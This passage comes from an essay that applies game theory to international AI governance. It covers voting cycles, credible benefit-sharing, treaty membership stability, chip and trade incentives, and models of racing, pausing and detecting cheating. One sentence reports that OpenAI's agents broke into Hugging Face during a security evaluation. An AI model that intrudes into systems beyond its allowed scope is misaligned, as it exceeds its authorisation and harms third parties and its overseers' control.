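|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, no inspections | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, 6 inspections | 1.7 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, 10 inspections | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.1 |

The ambitious and suspicious states prefer the second package to the first. The cautious and suspicious states prefer the third to the second. The cautious and ambitious states prefer the first to the third, which brings the three states back to the first package.

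The three states can't solve this by finding a cleverer package. On a map of possible packages, the lines through each pair of the states' favourites form a triangle, so no point lies on all three lines. Any proposal therefore lies off at least one line, and the two states whose favourites that line connects would both prefer the nearest point on it.

The states could avoid the problem by voting on each question separately. The middle position would then win each time, giving a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> and no inspections. But that outcome is stable only if nobody can reopen the two questions as a package. Without inspections, the suspicious state also couldn't check whether the others respect the limit, which could make the limit worthless to it. Negotiators have good reason to link limits and inspections, and once they do, they need a higher quota to be sure of a stable result.

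A board that fails Greenberg's test could keep overturning its own decisions under some combinations of preferences, but not all. If members who wanted stricter limits also wanted proportionally more frequent inspections, their favourite packages would lie along a single line, and a simple majority could be enough for a stable decision.

### Promises to pay later

Even when payment is possible, it may come too late. Much of the wealth that benefit-sharing would distribute doesn't exist yet, so a country that gives up its own programme today has to trust promises to share it later.

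The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that two states may fight even when a peaceful deal would leave both better off, because a state that is growing stronger can't commit to not exploiting its strength later. Robert Powell later showed that the same problem causes many bargaining breakdowns when power shifts quickly. Their argument fits an AI race well if the leader expects to pull further ahead, though neither was writing about AI.

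Suppose the benefits of AI are worth 1 in total, with 0.1 available now and 0.9 later. The leader's position is improving, and the follower will be able to keep only 20% of the later benefits, whatever the leader promises today. The leader can hand over all of the 0.1 available now, and the follower can count on another 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 later, so the most the leader can credibly offer is 0.28.

Now suppose the follower can get 0.45 by acting at once, perhaps through an all-out race that wastes a tenth of the benefits and in which each side can expect half of the rest. It will refuse the 0.28. Both sides would prefer an equal split of 0.5 each, but the follower has no reason to believe the leader would honour it.

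The follower would accept a deal if it could be sure of keeping about 39% of the later benefits, since 0.1 + 0.39 × 0.9 is just over 0.45. It would also accept if a little over 31% of the benefits were available now and the leader gave it all of that share.

A follower has little reason to trust such a promise, because similar ones have been hard to keep once the sums became large. Dennis and colleagues report that only 5 of 31 rich countries exceeded the United Nations' decades-old target for foreign aid in 2023. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to a nonprofit, but by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop this model to attract investors.

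Companies can partly solve the problem with a contract. If two labs are in the same country, a court can enforce a profit-sharing agreement years later, provided antitrust law allows the agreement. No court has comparable power over states. A leading state could give the follower shares in its AI companies, but it could freeze them later, as the United States and its allies froze Russian central bank reserves in 2022.

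The leader could also borrow against its future income to pay more now. In the example, it would need to raise another 0.17. That might work if the follower mainly wanted money. It would do little for a follower that feared for its security, because the leader can't provide its future restraint in advance.

Chips are harder to take back than money, and they would help the follower protect its share later. But they would also help it compete, and may make it strong enough to abandon the deal as well as enforce it. Dennis and colleagues cite models in which sharing technology narrows the gap between the two sides and so encourages a laggard to enter a race it would otherwise have avoided.

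When parties disagree about the future, they can find a deal easier to sign but harder to keep. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) imagine Alice and Bob, who must agree, before seeing a cake, on how a robot will divide it. To each, half the cake is worth 20 and the whole cake 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot gives everything to Alice when the cake is red and everything to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this to an equal split.

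The paper proves more generally that when parties hold different beliefs, an efficient agreement gives more weight over time to whoever predicted events better. Two governments that disagreed about how soon AI would become dangerous might therefore both prefer a treaty that gave more control to whichever turned out to be right. But once it was clear which one was right, the other would have less control and would gain by breaking the treaty. Fixed shares of control would look worse to both at signing, but they may last longer if nobody can enforce the treaty.

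The parties can also try to slow the shift in power. If a limit on training runs kept the leader from pulling too far ahead, the follower might still be able to defend 39% of the later benefits, and an offer it would otherwise refuse would become credible. The leader would have to accept the limit before the follower gave up its programme, and the limit would have to hold for as long as payments were due.

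## Would some states or labs do better by staying outside?

In many cases, a state or lab would probably do better by staying outside. If oversight of large training runs makes a disaster less likely, it also protects the states and labs that refuse it. A government could stay out, leave its own labs unrestricted and free-ride on the safety that the others produce. A free-rider is happy for the others to carry on without it, unlike a group in the quarrels over permits, which broke away to take something from the rest.

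Staying out is less attractive if the agreement would collapse without the outsider, or if members get something that outsiders can't.

### Which groups hold together

The usual test comes from *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983). In the paper's model, some firms in an industry form a cartel and produce less to raise the price. Firms outside the cartel sell at the same high price without cutting production, so they always earn more than members. But the price falls when a member leaves, and in a small industry it may fall so far that the firm would earn less than it did as a member.

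A cartel is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. With a finite number of identical firms, some cartel always meets both conditions. One can be found by starting with no cartel and adding firms one at a time for as long as the next firm would gain by joining. When this stops, no outsider would gain by joining. No member would gain by leaving either, because the last firm gained by joining and all the firms are identical.

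But the stable cartel may be too small to matter. In an example from d'Aspremont and colleagues, it has three members in any industry of four or more firms. With ten firms, those three raise the price by only about 2%.

### Ten states and a treaty

In the early 1990s the economist Scott Barrett, and separately Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco, applied this test to environmental treaties. Barrett (1994) notes in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* that no third party can enforce such a treaty, so states must find it in their own interest to belong. McEvoy and Stranlund (2006), in *Enforcing 'Self-Enforcing' International Environmental Agreements*, call the term "self-enforcing" a bit misleading because it refers to stable membership, not to whether members secretly break the rules.

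Suppose ten identical states can each adopt compute oversight. A state that adopts it gives up 3.5 units of benefit and provides every state, including itself, with 1 unit of safety benefit. No state will adopt it alone, because it would have a net loss of 2.5 units.

States that sign an agreement decide together whether to adopt oversight. With m members, each adoption brings the group a benefit of m at a cost of 3.5, so the group adopts only if it has at least four members. Each member then gets m − 3.5, and each outsider gets m.

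| Members | Each member gets | A member who left would get | Each outsider gets | An outsider who joined would get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 4 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 9 | – | – |

If one of four members leaves, the other three give up oversight and the leaver gets 0 instead of 0.5. If one of five leaves, the other four continue it and the leaver gets 4 instead of 1.5. So a four-member agreement is the only stable one that produces any oversight. Having no agreement is also stable, since nobody gains by being the first to join. The ten states get 26 in total from the four-member agreement, compared with 65 if all of them joined.

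The stable agreement would still have four members if there were a hundred states. Its size depends on the ratio of cost to benefit, and more states join when each has less to gain from full membership. If adoption cost 9.5, all ten states would join, but each would gain only 0.5. If it cost 1.5, just two would join, even though full membership would give every state 8.5. Barrett also concluded from his own two models, which are more detailed, that self-enforcing treaties can achieve little.

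States can also choose how strict to be. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, works through a case in which the cost of restraint rises with the square of the restraint. In convenient units, a group of m members does best when each restrains itself by m − 1, which gives each member a payoff of (m − 1)²/2. If one state leaves, the others restrain themselves slightly less, and the state that left gets a payoff of (m − 1)(m − 2) from their restraint. Staying is therefore at least as good as leaving only if the group has three or fewer members.

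Real treaties are much bigger than this. The average environmental agreement has 25 members, according to Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, and nearly every country has joined the Paris Agreement on climate change. One explanation is that large treaties require less of their members. In the example with a choice of strictness, suppose ten members always did only two ninths of what would be best for them jointly. Each would restrain itself by 2 and get 16, and none would gain by leaving. Full restraint by all ten would give each of them 40.5, but the strict agreement among three gives its members only 2 and outsiders 6.

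A duty to report large training runs might attract more states than a licensing system would. That would be an improvement only if reporting by itself reduced the danger. If safety depends on stopping certain runs, a reporting agreement could do very little to reduce the danger, even with many members.

### Few players, and unequal ones

The small size of stable agreements is less discouraging for AI than for climate change, because AI has fewer major players. If only five states had frontier labs, an agreement of four would cover most of them. Each state would still prefer to be the one outside. It would gain safety from the others' restraint, and a lab that kept training while its rivals paused could also win their customers.

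The players are also unequal. Suppose one of the ten states is much more exposed to AI risks and gets a benefit of 4 from each adoption instead of 1. It will adopt oversight even if no other state does, because its benefit of 4 exceeds the cost of 3.5. Adopting costs each of the other states 2.5 after counting its own benefit, so the exposed state can pay it a little over 2.5 to adopt and still come out almost 1.5 ahead. It can make this deal with each of the nine separately, so no state has to worry about what the rest will do.

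The United States could perhaps bring in many smaller states with payments, but probably not China. Payments can also backfire. Harstad cites work by Michael Hoel and Kerstin Schneider in which payments lead to more emissions, and a state that expects to be paid for joining has a reason to hold out. But he also cites later work by Barrett, who found that a large agreement among very unequal countries may be impossible without payments.

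### When everyone has to join

So far each adoption has added the same amount of safety. Suppose instead that one unrestrained developer could cause the disaster that the others are trying to avoid. Then each of the ten states gets a benefit of 10 if all adopt oversight and nothing otherwise. With full membership each state nets 6.5, and a state that left would get nothing, so none leaves.

Having no agreement is also stable, because a state that adopts oversight alone loses 3.5. A state should adopt only if it thinks there is more than a 35% chance that all the others will. If it treats the other nine states' decisions as independent, it must be about 89% sure that each will adopt. With five states in total, that figure falls to about 77%, so states in a smaller group need less confidence in each other.

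Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find a similar pair of outcomes in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which models two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence. They assume racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both states think a catastrophe would be bad enough, a mutual pause is stable, but under some conditions a mutual race is too.

In another part of the model, the leading state pauses while the one behind keeps racing because it sees a small chance to overtake. This suggests that the developer most likely to stay outside may be one that is behind. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and its results depend on how governments weigh a catastrophe against military or economic supremacy, which is very hard to measure.

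The benefits probably fall somewhere between steady gains from each member and no gain until everyone joins. If each adoption again brings a benefit of 1, and each state also gets a bonus when all ten adopt, a bonus of just over 2.5 is enough to make full membership stable. The agreement of four remains stable too, because an outsider who joins as the fifth member gets 1.5 instead of 4, and only the last state to join gains by joining. Gradually adding members to a small agreement might therefore never lead to the large one, even though every state would be happy to stay in the large one once it existed.

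Who could ruin an AI agreement by staying out depends on who is near the frontier. Today the United States and China are the obvious cases, but the list would grow as other states' labs caught up or algorithms improved.

### What the others do next

As with the factories that share a lake, what a breakaway group can get depends on what the others do next. Suppose all ten states have joined and some of them leave. With the original numbers, each leaver would get:

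| States that leave together | If the rest keep cooperating | If the rest split up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 1.5 |

Each of the ten states gets 6.5 by staying. If the others would stay together, a group of one, two or three states gains by leaving. If the others would instead split up and each pursue its own interest, no group gains by leaving, so the equal division among all ten is in the core.

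*The Core of an Economy With Multilateral Environmental Externalities* (Chander and Tulkens, 1994) uses the more pessimistic assumption to show that a worldwide environmental agreement can be stable. *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements* (Chander and Tulkens, 2006) criticizes the standard treaty model for assuming that countries are identical, an assumption that lets economists describe a treaty by its number of signatories and ignore who does what and who pays.

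Their solution relies on payments between unequal states. Suppose each state's adoption of oversight is worth 2 to a leading AI state and 4 to each of two other states. Adoption costs the leader 8, because it has the most development to restrain, and costs the others 6 each. If all three adopt, the others get 6 each, but the leader gets 3 × 2 − 8 = −2, so it will refuse.

Under Chander and Tulkens' formula, the states pool their costs, and each pays in proportion to how much it gains from a little more safety. The total cost is 20. The leader receives a fifth of the benefit from each adoption, so it pays 4 instead of 8, while the other two states pay 8 each instead of 6. The leader ends up with 2 and the others with 4 each. No group can do better by breaking away if the states outside it act separately and in their own interest. The other two states could get only 2 each without the leader,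 and the leader could get nothing alone.

But if the leader left, the two other states would gain by keeping oversight between themselves. The leader would then get 4 without taking part, more than its 2 under the formula. The others can still keep it in by giving it another 1 each, which leaves them with 3 each.

No payments can keep all ten identical states in the agreement if the others would carry on after one left. Each state could get 9 by leaving, so keeping all ten would take 90, but together they produce only 65. *Internal vs. core coalitional stability in the environmental externality game* (Tulkens, 2014) reports the same contrast in a numerical climate model, where the worldwide agreement was in the core but not internally stable.

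If one of ten states leaves, the remaining nine get 5.5 each if they keep cooperating and nothing if they split up, so the leaver has good reason to expect them to continue. The nine might still suspend oversight for a while if they expected this to bring the leaver back. *The Gamma-Core and Coalition Formation* (Chander, 2003) uses a similar argument to defend the assumption that the others would stop cooperating, for groups that care about the final outcome and can merge or break apart freely. If the payoffs are yearly, each of the nine would lose 5.5 in a one-year suspension and gain an extra 1 a year once the leaver returned. They would need five and a half years to make up that loss, which is a long time in AI, and development would be unrestrained during the suspension.

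A milder response may be easier to believe. In a model by Harstad and Marco Battaglini, countries that lose a partner sign only a short agreement while they wait for it to return. They invest less in clean technology during that time, because a country that has already invested can expect tougher demands in the next negotiation. This also hurts the country that left, so a larger agreement can hold together. The equivalent for AI might be investment in safety research or inspection equipment, but the result depends on states investing before they negotiate again.

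Larger agreements can be stable even without a deliberate threat if states look ahead. Suppose states can leave but not rejoin, and each considers where a series of departures would end. If one of eight members left, others would follow until only four remained. The first to leave would end up with a payoff of 4 instead of 4.5, so an agreement of eight is also stable. An agreement of ten is not stable, because two states could leave and get 8 each, knowing that the other eight would stay.

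Outsiders could also form a second agreement. If two separate groups of four adopted oversight, each member would get 4.5, and neither group would lose a member. Eight of the ten states would then have oversight, compared with four under a single agreement. In a related result for climate, VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* reports that negotiating with only the twenty or so largest emitters would help, even if the talks produced two or three competing treaties.

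For AI, this might mean one agreement led by the United States and another led by China. But the arithmetic assumes each bloc benefits from the other's restraint. If each saw the other's restraint mainly as a chance to get ahead, two agreements might do little for safety.

### Waiting for named members

An agreement could be written to take effect only after certain named states have joined. If all ten states are named, a state that refuses gets nothing and a state that joins gets 6.5, so all of them should join.

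Whether the clause works depends on what the others would do if one refused. When each adoption adds safety, the other nine could still get 5.5 each by dropping the clause and going ahead, and the tenth might count on them to do so. The clause is much more believable when one missing developer would ruin the agreement, because the nine would then gain nothing by going ahead. It also removes the need for trust at the start. Nobody gives up the 3.5 until everyone has joined, so a state can sign early without being 89% sure that each of the others will join.

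Naming the states that must join before the agreement takes effect is better than requiring any eight of ten, because under an eight-of-ten rule each state would hope to be one of the two left out. However, each named state can stop the agreement from taking effect, and may demand large concessions before signing. The clause must also cover later departures, for example by suspending everyone's duties if a named member leaves. Otherwise a state could join, wait for the agreement to take effect and then quit.

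### Chips for members only

Members could also reserve something valuable for themselves. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes an agreement in which states regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits and keep dangerous AI capabilities from spreading to nonmembers. States that don't comply could lose access to advanced chips and large-scale cloud computing. Belfield's proposed chip agreement would work similarly.

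In the ten-state example, a state gains 2.5 by leaving any agreement with five or more members. Chip access worth more than 2.5 would keep every member in and persuade outsiders to join. For a country with no frontier labs, oversight is a small burden and foreign chips may be the only good ones available, so chip access in exchange for oversight should be attractive.

China is harder to persuade. The United States already withholds its best chips, so it can't threaten to take them away. It could offer them as a reward for joining, but that would strengthen its main rival. The offer would also lose value if China made enough good chips of its own. O'Keefe accepts that such chip production would seriously weaken the agreement unless China were a member.

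The chip club has even less power over the United States. If the United States stayed out, the other members could withhold Dutch lithography machines or Taiwanese chips, but they would be confronting a country that many of them depend on for technology and military protection. The proposal assumes that the United States wants to lead the agreement, and Trump's opposition to "globalist regulation" makes that doubtful for now.

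American chip policy has so far rewarded things other than strict oversight of labs. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the AI diffusion rule as putting almost no restrictions on a small set of close allies, keeping existing bans on countries such as China and Russia, and placing most countries in a middle group. The Trump administration signalled that it would repeal the rule before it took effect in May 2025. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended working with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia on secure data centres, with safeguards to keep them from overtaking the United States in compute. Under either the rule or the CNAS proposal, a country that adopted strict oversight of its labs would not automatically get more chips.

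Sharing benefits is also difficult because, as O'Keefe warns, a state might leave the agreement and keep the compute and model weights it had received. (Weights are the numerical settings that make up a trained model.) Members could instead give the state access they can cut off, to chips in someone else's data centre. That protects the agreement better, but a state that wants independence will value this access less than having its own compute and weights.

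### Trade penalties

Members could also restrict trade with outsiders. Harstad mentions work by Barrett on sanctions against free-riders and by William Nordhaus on linking climate agreements to trade. In the ten-state example, a penalty of more than 2.5 has the same effect as chip access worth that much.

The size of the penalty probably depends on how many states impose it. Suppose each member's restrictions add 0.5 to the penalty on an outsider. Four members can impose a penalty of only 2, which is too small to make anyone join, but six can impose a penalty of 3, which makes every outsider want to join. A trade penalty could therefore protect a large agreement but be unable to create one, unless the first members were big markets.

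Penalties also hurt the states that impose them, so nine members might threaten to cut trade with a tenth state but decide against it once that state had refused to join. The threat would be more credible against a small economy than against the United States or China, which could retaliate.

It also matters whether the behaviour deserves a penalty. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models developers who can slow down unsafe competitors by giving up some of their own speed. Such penalties can make development safer, but they can also hold back innovation when the risk is low enough to be worth taking. Speeding up safe developers instead avoids that problem in several of the paper's scenarios. In the model, though, a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. The case for penalties is stronger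 when a disaster would harm everyone.

Labs have less freedom to stay outside than states do. A lab can decline to sign the White House Accord, but it can't opt out of a law in its own country. Governments with large markets can also regulate foreign labs that sell there, as the EU does through its AI Act.

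## Would a member gain by breaking the agreement and racing?

Whether a member would gain by racing depends mainly on how far ahead it could get before the others noticed, and on how dangerous it expects the resulting race to be. Even a member that signed willingly may be tempted to race in secret if detection is slow and the danger seems small. It does better by keeping the agreement if the others would notice quickly, or if a race would probably end in disaster for everyone.

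The most pessimistic view is that an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In one version, from *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a country's security equals its own AI capability minus a rivalry coefficient times its rival's capability. Suppose racing raises a country's capability from 1 to 2. Racing then adds 1 to its security whether or not its rival races, so both race.

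However, this formula leaves out the risk of a shared disaster. With a coefficient of 0.5, each country gets 0.5 if both hold back and 1 if both race, so on this formula alone both are right to race. Mutual racing is worse for both only if the coefficient is above 1 or if racing carries another risk. Models that include the risk of a shared disaster often produce less bleak results.

### The first to defect

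Onni Aarne and James Petrie include that risk in a model of two blocs in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each bloc. Either can secretly break it, and once the other finds out, both race. The race ends in catastrophe with probability P(doom), which leaves both with 0. Otherwise the winner gets U(W) and the loser gets 0. P(W|D) is the chance that the first bloc to defect wins the race. Neither bloc gains by defecting if

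U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

Aarne and Petrie suggest that a win might be worth 1.5 and that the risk of catastrophe might be 10%. A bloc would then need at least a 74% chance of winning before it gained by defecting. They base the 10% loosely on a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The 1.5 is a guess about how much states want to dominate, and the result is sensitive to it:

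| Value of winning | Risk of catastrophe | Agreement holds if the first defector's chance of winning is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10% | 93% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 1.5 | 30% | 95% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 3 | 40% | 56% |

If the blocs are evenly matched, the first to defect should have at least a 50% chance of winning the race. An agreement that fails once that chance reaches 56% therefore leaves very little room for slow detection.

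The paper also claims that cooperation is stable, whatever the defector's chance of winning, if P(doom) is above 1/U(W). This shortcut doesn't follow from the paper's inequality. If a win is worth 3 and the risk is 40%, the agreement would pass this test, because 40% is more than a third. But a defector with a 90% chance of winning would expect 3 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 1.62, which is more than the 1 it would get by cooperating, so it would defect. The correct threshold is 1 − 1/U(W), or 67% here. The shortcut can make an unstable agreement look safe whenever a win is worth more than 2. For a win worth 1.5, it is too strict, since it requires a risk of 67% when 33% is enough.

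Another doubtful assumption, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, is that losing to a rival is as bad as a catastrophe. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, defecting would be less risky, and the 74% limit would fall to 68%.

Even a stable agreement can fail if the blocs don't trust each other. Suppose the first bloc to defect has a 70% chance of winning and the paper's other values stay the same. Its expected payoff is 0.945, and the other bloc's is 0.405. If both defect at once, with equal chances of winning, each expects 0.675. So each bloc does best by doing what its rival does, whether that is keeping the agreement or racing, which game theorists call a stag hunt. A bloc needs to be at least 83% sure that its rival will keep the agreement before it does the same. If faster detection cut the first defector's chance of winning to 55%, it would need to be only 21% sure.

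A bloc already ahead may not want to join. If it has an 80% chance of winning without an agreement, it expects 1.08 from racing, slightly more than the 1 it would get as a member. The bloc behind expects only 0.27 from racing, so it could offer the leader a concession worth 0.08 or more and still be better off with an agreement, provided it could deliver something the leader wanted.

### Racing, pacing, or either

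In that model, one breach starts a race that neither side can slow. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change speed at any time, from 0 (a full pause) to 1 (racing). Each firm's profit is e<sup>αA − βB</sup>, where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate β.

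The shared disaster is possible only once the more capable firm passes a safety threshold. The threshold advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, and pacing means staying at the threshold as it moves. The hazard, the rate at which disaster can strike, never falls as the firm gets further above the threshold.

Because the hazard can rise during a race, Fudenberg and Koh summarize it with an "effective hazard". This is the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the threshold worth the same to the firms as the real one. The result depends on where it falls:

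| Effective hazard | What can happen in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not permanent racing by both firms whatever the situation |

These results are for strategies that depend only on the firms' current capabilities and the safety threshold.

The lower cutoff comes from comparing two firms that both race with two that both pace. When both race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), which is worth the danger only if the hazard is lower than that. The upper cutoff applies to a firm whose rival will race regardless. If the firm slows to the safe speed, it gives up growth of (1 − g)α without slowing its rival, so it takes a higher hazard to make it slow down alone.

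For example, if α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, two firms tied at the threshold each value pacing at 0.40 and racing at 0.345 per unit of current profit, so both prefer to pace. But in the paper's example of a firm slightly ahead of a rival that never slows down, the leader gets 0.340 if it waits for the rival to catch up and 0.345 if it races immediately, so the race continues.

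Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If g rises to 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger is enough to sustain pacing. Greater patience also helps sustain pacing when the hazard rises during a race, because patient firms give more weight to the higher danger later.

Pacing would require a leading lab or country to give up its lead. In the strategy that Fudenberg and Koh construct, the leader holds back while the firm behind races to catch up, and then both move at the safe speed. If capability is already far above the safety threshold, the leader loses so much by waiting that it races forever. An agreement to pace would therefore be easier to start before the leading developers had gone far beyond what safety research could handle.

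### How bad a catastrophe has to be

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presented an early formal model of AI races. Each developer decides once how much safety to give up for speed. According to Roussel and colleagues, competition in the model can push developers to skimp on safety, and knowing more about rivals' progress can make this worse.

Roussel and colleagues build on that work by modeling two states that can each race or pause, but they allow the harm from a catastrophe to exceed the value of winning. Without a catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. The 15% risk of catastrophe applies if the winner raced, and both states lose C if a catastrophe occurs. Racing improves a state's odds of winning against a rival that pauses, and the improvement is larger when capability closely determines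 who wins.

The formulas give two thresholds for C when the states are equally capable. Above the lower one, a state will pause if its rival does. Above the higher one, it will pause even if its rival races. Between the two, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable.

| Conditions | Pauses if the rival does | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty about who will win | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
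| Winner takes all, moderate uncertainty | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the value of a win, low uncertainty | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |

When the winner takes all and the outcome is fairly predictable, a mutual pause can last only if a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good. A state that took extinction seriously would easily meet this condition.

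A large lead can make a pause harder to agree on. Suppose C is 2 and the leader would win 90% of the time if both states paused or both raced. The leader pauses, because it would still win 67% of the time against a racing laggard. But the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 10% to 33% by racing, so it races. It would join a pause only if C were above about 3.7.

In the paper's equations, one of the two states still gets superintelligence even with a "pause", though more safely. States might react differently to a ban with no end date, under which neither would get it.

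Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control of AI is growing, and cite opinion polls, open letters and government summits. These are fairly weak evidence of what governments would give up. Two of the authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, but this doesn't affect the algebra.

### What a rival can see

Labs often have more capable models in-house than they have released. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their model by assuming that a new capability stays hidden for a fixed time, until the firm deploys it. A firm that secretly races builds a lead of (1 − g) times this delay before its rival can react, where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed. If safety advances at half of full speed and the delay is six months, the lead is worth three months of full-speed development. The rival can then race too, but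 it can't close the gap, because both firms are then moving at full speed.

Below the lower hazard cutoff, pacing fails with any delay in disclosure. If the hazard is high enough, pacing can survive any delay, because a firm would stay at the safe speed even after learning that its rival had cheated. In the middle region, pacing survives only if the delay is short, and a moderately dangerous technology needs much quicker disclosure than a very dangerous one. With constant risk and the values used above, the paper's formula gives a maximum delay of 0.09 time units at a hazard of 0.6 and 0.61 at 0.9.

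Labs have a selfish reason to accept embedded evaluators. If a lab lets outsiders report on its internal models, its rivals have less reason to race as a precaution, and they can reassure the lab in the same way.

However, the extension assumes that a model becomes dangerous only when the firm deploys it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation, so models can be dangerous before deployment. This danger might discourage a member from cheating, since the cheater would face it too, but its rivals would be exposed before they knew that anyone had cheated.

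Slow detection can also prolong a race that both sides want to end. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if all his competitors joined, and he answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed but said such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and model two firms that can stop but can't restart. In their model, the danger comes from developing the technology rather than using it, so it ends once both firms have stopped.

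If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both eventually stop, but rivalry can make them stop dangerously late. In one of the paper's examples, a firm with no serious rival would stop after 1.9 units of time, by which point the chance of disaster would be about 44%. Two competing firms could go on for 3.5 units, which would raise the chance to about 78%.

If firms learn slowly enough that a rival has stopped, racing forever can be an equilibrium. A firm that stops falls behind while its unaware rival keeps racing, and it still faces the danger the rival creates. If firms learn faster, the race always ends, but each firm would prefer to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped.

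Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that suspect their rival might be a "crazy type" that never stops. In a simplified case, every equilibrium ends in disaster if trust is low. At intermediate trust, the firms may stop immediately or race to disaster. At high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. More transparency can backfire at intermediate trust, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. Stopping immediately becomes an equilibrium again only when detection is fast enough.

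These results differ from the 2016 finding that information about rivals can be dangerous because the models involve different kinds of information. In the 2016 model, developers learn how close the race is, which can tempt them to cut corners. In the newer models, they learn whether a rival has slowed down, and they can respond. An inspector might therefore do best to confirm that each lab is within its limits without telling the others how far ahead or behind it is. That would be difficult if the limits depended on capability.

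### How long a pause can last

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) works out how much detection a pause needs and what it costs. In Gan's scenario, two countries stop capability research but continue safety research. One is six months behind and has made most of its progress by learning from the leader. If it secretly resumes, it needs 12 months to catch up, because there is less left to learn from the leader as the gap closes.

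In the main example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats without being caught in time gets 3.2, leaving the other with 0.6. If the other country catches the cheat in time, it restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. A country therefore gains nothing by cheating if the chance of being caught in time is at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%. Inspectors who take 31 months on average to find a breach would have about that chance of finding one within the 12-month window.

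This standard is surprisingly low, but meeting it only ensures that a country could not expect to gain by cheating. A country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Governments worried about a reckless rival, or one that had misjudged its chances, would want much better monitoring.

The standard also rises during the pause. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips, doubling their compute every six months, so a cheater can catch up faster the later it starts:

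| Months into the pause | Time a cheater needs to catch up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months |

Neither country will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. At the assumed price, that buys enough monitoring as long as a cheater needs at least 6.9 months to catch up, so the pause can last 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the pause would not be worth starting. Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, calls for the United States and China to pause for five years (60 months).

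Similar rivals have an even harder time. A follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, less than the 6.9-month minimum.

All these dates come from illustrative payoffs, and Gan acknowledges that there is no evidence to guide some of these payoffs. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat. In the calibration, the leader still reaches the final stage first after restarting on schedule, so a follower that cared only about finishing first would gain little by cheating.

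The mechanism is more convincing than the dates. A treaty that stops training runs but lets countries keep stockpiling chips becomes easier to break every month. Limiting the number of new chips would slow this and probably be easier to check than a ban on research.

### Threats

In most of these models, a country complies mainly because it expects its rival to race too if it cheats. But a rival that badly wants to avoid a catastrophe may prefer falling behind to racing. In Gan's example, each country values survival at 1 and strategic control at 4. If we raise the value of survival to 4, the victim of a breach gets 2.8 by racing and 3.0 by waiting, so it waits. The cheater then gets 5.6, more than the 5.2 it would get by complying.

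With Gan's other numbers, the threat to race stops being believable once survival is worth more than 3, but cheating stays tempting until survival is worth 8. Between those values, countries would still be tempted to cheat but would be too worried about survival to retaliate by racing, so an agreement between them would need some other penalty.

The threat of force is one much-discussed way to deter racing. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) outlines how states might deter each other by threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres.

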